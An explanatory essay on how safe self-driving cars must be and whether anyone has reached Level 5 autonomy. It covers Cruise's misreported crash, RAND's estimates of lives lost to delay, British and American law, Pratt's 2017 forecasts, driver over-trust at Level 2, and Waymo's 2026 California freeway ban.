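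Cruise lost its permits after a crash that a human had started, but the department suspended them partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

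Nobody can tell from this case what would have happened to a company that reported everything immediately. The authorities would also be unforgiving toward a human driver who dragged an injured person and then gave them an incomplete account. California regulators punished one operator but let Waymo continue to carry passengers in the same city, which is evidence against a general intolerance of machines.

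### The cost of waiting

Whether people should tolerate deaths caused by machines depends partly on how many people die while society waits for safer machines. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled these deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the results with two possible futures.

In the first future, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. Sales begin slowly, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80 percent of all miles. They improve as they drive, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than human drivers. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the second future, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30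 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 cases, and in most of them in the near term too. This result depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road, and on the public not turning against them after a crash. Liu and colleagues argue that the public could easily turn against them, so allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers might backfire. But they concede that requiring a fourfold or fivefold improvement would deny the cars the driving experience they need to reach it. Kalra herself thought the right answer lay somewhere between the two policies, because a major backlash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had no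 influence on the work.

Neither future came about. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and the city-by-city spread of driverless taxis is closer to the pilot studies that Kalra favoured. In February 2017 she compared self-driving cars to teenage drivers, who need practice on real roads but endanger others while they get it, so the law restricts them. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a lower standard might do for demonstration projects in controlled conditions, and a higher one for widespread consumer use. This staged approach loses far fewer lives to delay than a ban until 2040, and puts far fewer people at risk than selling barely better cars to everyone.

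### Objections to the average driver as a standard

The RAND model adds up deaths across the country. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues that a lower total is not enough.

One of his objections is that driverless cars may shift risk from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 people inside cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and that driverless cars would kill 40 people inside cars and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a quarter, but deaths would rise by three-quarters among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars. Waymo's record is good evidence against this objection for its own cars. They injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and Slotkin cites a company figure of 84 percent fewer crashes with injured cyclists. That record doesn't cover other companies' cars,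 so regulators still have a reason to demand separate figures for each group.

Koopman also objects that a machine may fail where a careful human would not. Most drivers who had just hit someone would get out and look before moving the car, but Cruise's software moved the car without such a check. People who judge safety by the average can reply that a death is equally bad whatever causes it, so a few strange new crashes are worth accepting if they replace many ordinary ones. This argument is persuasive when the strange crashes are unavoidable, but much weaker once a company knows about a fault, because every car with the same software may repeat it and the company can usually correct them all.

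Shared software can also make many cars fail at once. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals went dark across a third of the city and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections to wait for confirmation from remote staff. None crashed, and nobody was hurt. He points out that the stalled cars made the news, even though about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day. His complaint is fair as far as deaths are concerned, but stopped cars can block a street when emergency vehicles need it, and a crash count wouldn't include that harm.

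Koopman's remaining objection is that a company should not be able to excuse negligent driving by pointing to its fleet's good average. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone cannot escape responsibility by pointing to 30 years without a crash. One reply is that the law can hold companies liable without keeping their cars off the road. At the 2017 hearing, Anders Karrberg said Volvo would accept product liability if its system malfunctioned while the car was driving itself. That promise would help an injured person only if they could show a malfunction, which is harder than showing that a car ran a red light. Koopman proposes judging the computer's driving as a court would judge a human's, which avoids this problem and would not require the cars to be any safer before they go on the road.

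*On the Alleged Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that buyers should compare a self-driving car with the safest ordinary cars of a similar price, rather than with the average. That is the right test for someone choosing a car, but not for a city deciding whether to allow a self-driving taxi service.

### What the law requires

Pratt wanted government and the public, not engineers, to set the standard. He told Ackerman that until they did, companies should be careful not to introduce technology that society was not ready to accept. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) considers the most important ethical issue to be who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data.

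Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Parliament did not set a number, so officials still have to decide what crash rate a careful and competent driver would have.

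The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. A company that did in Britain what Cruise did would therefore risk prosecution under a law written for the purpose. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

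American federal law has no comparable standard for driving. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights and barely address how well a computer drives. NHTSA, the road safety agency, does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it can require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A company can apply for an exemption to leave out required equipment, such as a brake pedal, on up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise some of the equipment standards for vehicles without manual controls, the kind of change Pratt had requested in 2017.

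The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 to create a national framework, but the Senate never did. States have filled much of the gap, which is why a California department could take Cruise's cars off the road. In a June 2026 poll, Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

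## Was Pratt right that no one was close to Level 5?

In January 2017 Pratt told the CES audience that nobody in the car or computing industries was "close to achieving true level 5 autonomy". He was referring only to cars that can drive anywhere, at any time and in any weather. He said that prototypes could already handle many situations, but that Level 5 would take many years of machine learning and far more test miles, real and simulated, than anyone had logged.

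Pratt was much more hopeful about Level 4. In the transcript from Toyota Research Institute, he called it almost Level 5, with a much shorter timetable. He thought several manufacturers would likely have Level 4 cars operating in specific locations "within a decade", a period that ends in January 2027. He expected taxi and car-sharing services to be the quickest way to market.

Some press reports blurred this distinction. GoAuto's *Robot cars ‘not even close’* (2017) opened with the claim that the industry was nowhere near launching "fully autonomous cars" and gave the Level 4 forecast only further down. Waymo's driverless taxis seem fully autonomous to their passengers, so a reader who stopped early might think that Waymo has since proved Pratt wrong. Ashley's *SAE Level 3 ‘hand off’ challenging AI researchers* (2017) quoted Pratt in blunter words than the official transcript but kept the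 reference to Level 5.

### What rivals expected

Pratt's caution stood out because other companies were giving dates. GoAuto collected three of their forecasts.

| Company | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Self-driving cars without a steering wheel or pedals, for taxi-style fleets, by 2021 | Ford launched none, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its system. |
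| General Motors | Most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. |
| Tesla | Fully autonomous Teslas ready by 2018, with regulatory approval up to three years later | Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars in 2026. |

Tesla had also announced in October 2016 that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, but it later had to replace the computers in many of those cars. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that the drivers of customers' Teslas remain legally responsible, so ten years after the announcement the cars are at Level 2.

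The General Motors forecast came true on time, but only at Level 4, in one place and for another company. Pratt's own Level 4 forecast was more accurate. Besides Waymo, the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were running driverless taxis in parts of several Chinese cities by 2025. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas that September, in a vehicle it builds itself. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

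Pratt was less accurate about who would do it. He spoke of manufacturers, but most of these companies came from computing. Ford and General Motors gave up their robotaxi projects. Toyota's cars for Waymo, which Toyota (2026) describes as Level 4, will start testing in Japan in 2027, about when Pratt's decade ends.

### Why Level 3 is hard

Pratt told the CES audience that some companies had decided to skip Levels 2 and 3 because the challenges might be too difficult. TRI was still working on both levels, but he warned that they depend on people doing things they are bad at.

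The difficulty at Level 3 is handing control back to the driver. At 65 miles per hour, a 15-second warning requires the car to detect trouble more than 1,400 feet ahead. Pratt told Ackerman that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returned too few points from distant cars to match human eyesight.

Better sensors solve only part of this. They might detect a mattress in the road 15 seconds ahead, but not a tyre that will burst in ten seconds. The car could instead stop by itself, since hard braking from 65 miles per hour on a dry road takes only about 200 feet. But a stationary car in a fast lane is also a hazard. Pratt, who grew up in New Jersey, noted that many highways there have nowhere to pull over and that a tunnel may have no side lane. A car that can always get itself to safety meets the main requirement of Level 4, so it would not need to hand control back to the driver.

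Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the best-known Level 3 system on sale, made the handover to the driver easier by limiting the car's speed. Mercedes launched it in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, where it worked on certain freeways at up to 40 miles per hour. The driver had ten seconds to take over, in which a car at that speed would cover about 590 feet. Mercedes later raised the German limit to about 59 miles per hour when the car was following another vehicle, so engineers made progress on the handover. But in 2026 the company left the system out of its revised S-Class, the model in which it had debuted.

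### Why Level 2 may get more dangerous as it improves

At Level 2 a driver may have a second or two to take over, or no warning at all if the sensors miss the danger. Pratt worried that drivers would trust such a car too much and stop paying attention.

He based this on research into Second World War radar operators, who became worse at spotting the enemy as their shifts wore on. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested the effect with a clock that had a single hand. The hand moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped twice as far, and people had to report each double jump. They missed more as time passed, even when they kept their eyes on the clock. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Pratt had his audience try the task for 20 seconds, clapping at each jump. Many missed some, and he then asked how they would do after two hours.

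Driving is less monotonous than watching a clock, and Pratt did not conclude that Level 2 was a bad idea. He said that long-haul truck drivers have comparatively good safety records, perhaps because they talk on the radio and look out for speed traps. TRI was finding that some mild secondary tasks helped people stay alert, though experts disagreed about whether to encourage such tasks.

Pratt told Ackerman that, paradoxically, the worst case for over-trust might be a car that needs its driver only once every 200,000 miles. Someone who replaces the car every 100,000 miles would have to intervene about once in every two cars, after years without a problem.

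Whether that car is more dangerous depends on how often drivers fail to step in. Suppose one car needs help every 200 miles and its alert driver misses one request in 10,000, or one every 2 million miles. If a better car needs help every 200,000 miles but its driver misses half the requests, there is one missed request every 400,000 miles, five times as many. If that driver missed only one request in 20, the better car would be safer. Improving a Level 2 car therefore makes it more dangerous only if the share of requests drivers miss rises by a larger factor than the number of requests falls.

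The paradox is dangerous only while a car is good enough for people to stop watching but not good enough to drive without them. American drivers have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles, according to the figures Kalra and Paddock used. If nobody ever took over and every missed request led to such a crash, a car that needed help every 200,000 miles would crash about 2.6 times as often as human drivers. A car that needed help every 2 million miles would crash less often than they do.

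Crash data are consistent with Pratt's worry but don't prove it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. Its researchers examined insurance claims and compared police-reported crash rates for BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Neither dataset showed whether the system was on when a crash happened. Drivers may have offset the system's benefits by paying less attention, or they may have seldom used it.

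Studies of drivers give more direct evidence. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes one in which using a Volvo system was associated with more distraction. In another, 14 people who had never used Level 2 drove a Tesla for a month while researchers tracked how often they set off its attention warnings. The car judged attention only by the force of hands on the steering wheel, which does not show where the driver is looking.

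Newer designs do more to check that the driver is paying attention. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that, in tests, Toyota's Lexus Teammate began its alerts four seconds after the driver looked away with both hands occupied and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, the car would travel about 1,500 feet in those 16 seconds. The ratings measure whether a car warns an inattentive driver but don't measure whether the warnings prevent crashes.

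How a system shares the steering may matter too. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* draws on a survey of 1,260 owners. Some of their cars kept lane-centring on when the driver adjusted the steering, while others switched it off. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reported that respondents ranked misuse of these systems and distraction by in-car features above mechanical faults, but an opinion survey can't show how many crashes misuse causes.

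Waymo avoids the Level 2 problem by having no driver to watch the road. In August 2026 the company used the phrase "false summit" to describe the idea of improving a driver-assistance system until it becomes fully autonomous. Waymo isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with Tesla, which is trying to do that. But Waymo's own cars reached Level 4 without first becoming a Level 2 product for the public.

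### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) counted 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculated from state data that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Fortune reported in November that the national total was more than half a million rides a week.

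These cars depend on preparation that a Level 5 car would not need. Waymo uses detailed maps as well as cameras, lidar and radar, and describes the maps as a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Pratt had already told Ackerman in 2017 that a company's cars would still be at Level 4 if they were fully autonomous only in areas it had mapped, even if it had mapped almost everywhere.

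Weather also limits them. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reported that the company's cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still working on snowier conditions. At 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November 2026, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco Bay Area service because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides. The decision was sensible, since ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. But people were still driving that Monday, and San Francisco's mayor also advised residents to use the day for errands and holiday travel.

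The cars also rely on remote staff when their software can't interpret a situation. Pratt was sceptical of remote drivers, because the connection may fail in a natural disaster and a person in a call centre can't suddenly grasp an emergency. Waymo's staff mostly advise the car while it continues to drive itself, so they don't have to take over in a split second. The connection is still a weakness, though. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars stopped to wait for confirmation from remote staff.

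### The California freeway ban

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways than on city streets. It began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. By late July it was returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

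On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

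Waymo responded that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets. Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways. The department has not said how long its review will take.

The absence of collisions is reassuring but doesn't resolve the department's concern. A car that drives into a closure can kill a worker, and regulators don't have to wait for a death to act when the same error keeps happening. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's spokesperson as saying the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective measures from May. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't resolve the concern either, because its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

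Pratt had described this kind of failure to Ackerman. He said a company will always try to fix a mistake, but the range of things a car may see is so large that fixing errors one at a time is like plugging leaks in a very big dam. Construction zones are a good example because their cones, signs and lane layouts change from one night to the next. In August, Waymo had written that its maps let the computer focus on new things such as a sudden detour, and that its newer models help it interpret a police officer's signals. In November, its cars got a road closure and a police manoeuvre wrong within two days.

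### Has anyone reached Level 5?

Pratt was right in 2017 that no one was close to Level 5, and despite nearly ten years of progress, no company has reached it. Waymo operates only in chosen cities, suspends service in some storms and cannot currently carry passengers on freeways. It describes its cars as Level 4, as do Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) in *Rise of the machines*, the Institute's study of Waymo's crashes. Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide and Zoox also keep their driverless taxis within limited areas, and Tesla's customers must supervise their cars.

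Even if Pratt was right, one could object that he chose the wrong test. Most car journeys are short and follow ordinary roads, and a taxi service needs to handle only the journeys it accepts. Level 4 services in enough cities could take over much of the country's driving without any car reaching Level 5. They can also prevent injuries long before then, as Waymo's record on city streets suggests. The objection is correct for a city deciding whether to license a robotaxi service, because the city needs to know how the cars perform within their limits. Pratt would probably have agreed, since he recommended Level 4 for such services in the same speech.

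He answered the broader argument by saying that "not all miles are the same". Most are so easy that people drive them while daydreaming, but a car must handle every mile of a route to complete it. If a car can't handle one mile in 1,000, and these miles are scattered at random, a 10-mile taxi ride has about a 1 percent chance of including one, while a 300-mile drive has about a 26 percent chance. A robotaxi company can decline the long trip, but someone who buys a car without a steering wheel may be stranded partway.

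Hard miles cluster in particular places and on particular days, so some people would hardly notice the limits and others would meet them constantly. Extending taxi services may not help everyone outside the cities. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and a rural taxi would probably have to travel further between riders. Gaps in service matter most to people who cannot drive. Pratt named them in 2016 as one of TRI's reasons for working on automated cars. When Waymo stops for a storm, a passenger with a licence and a car can drive instead, but a blind passenger has to find another way to travel or stay at home.
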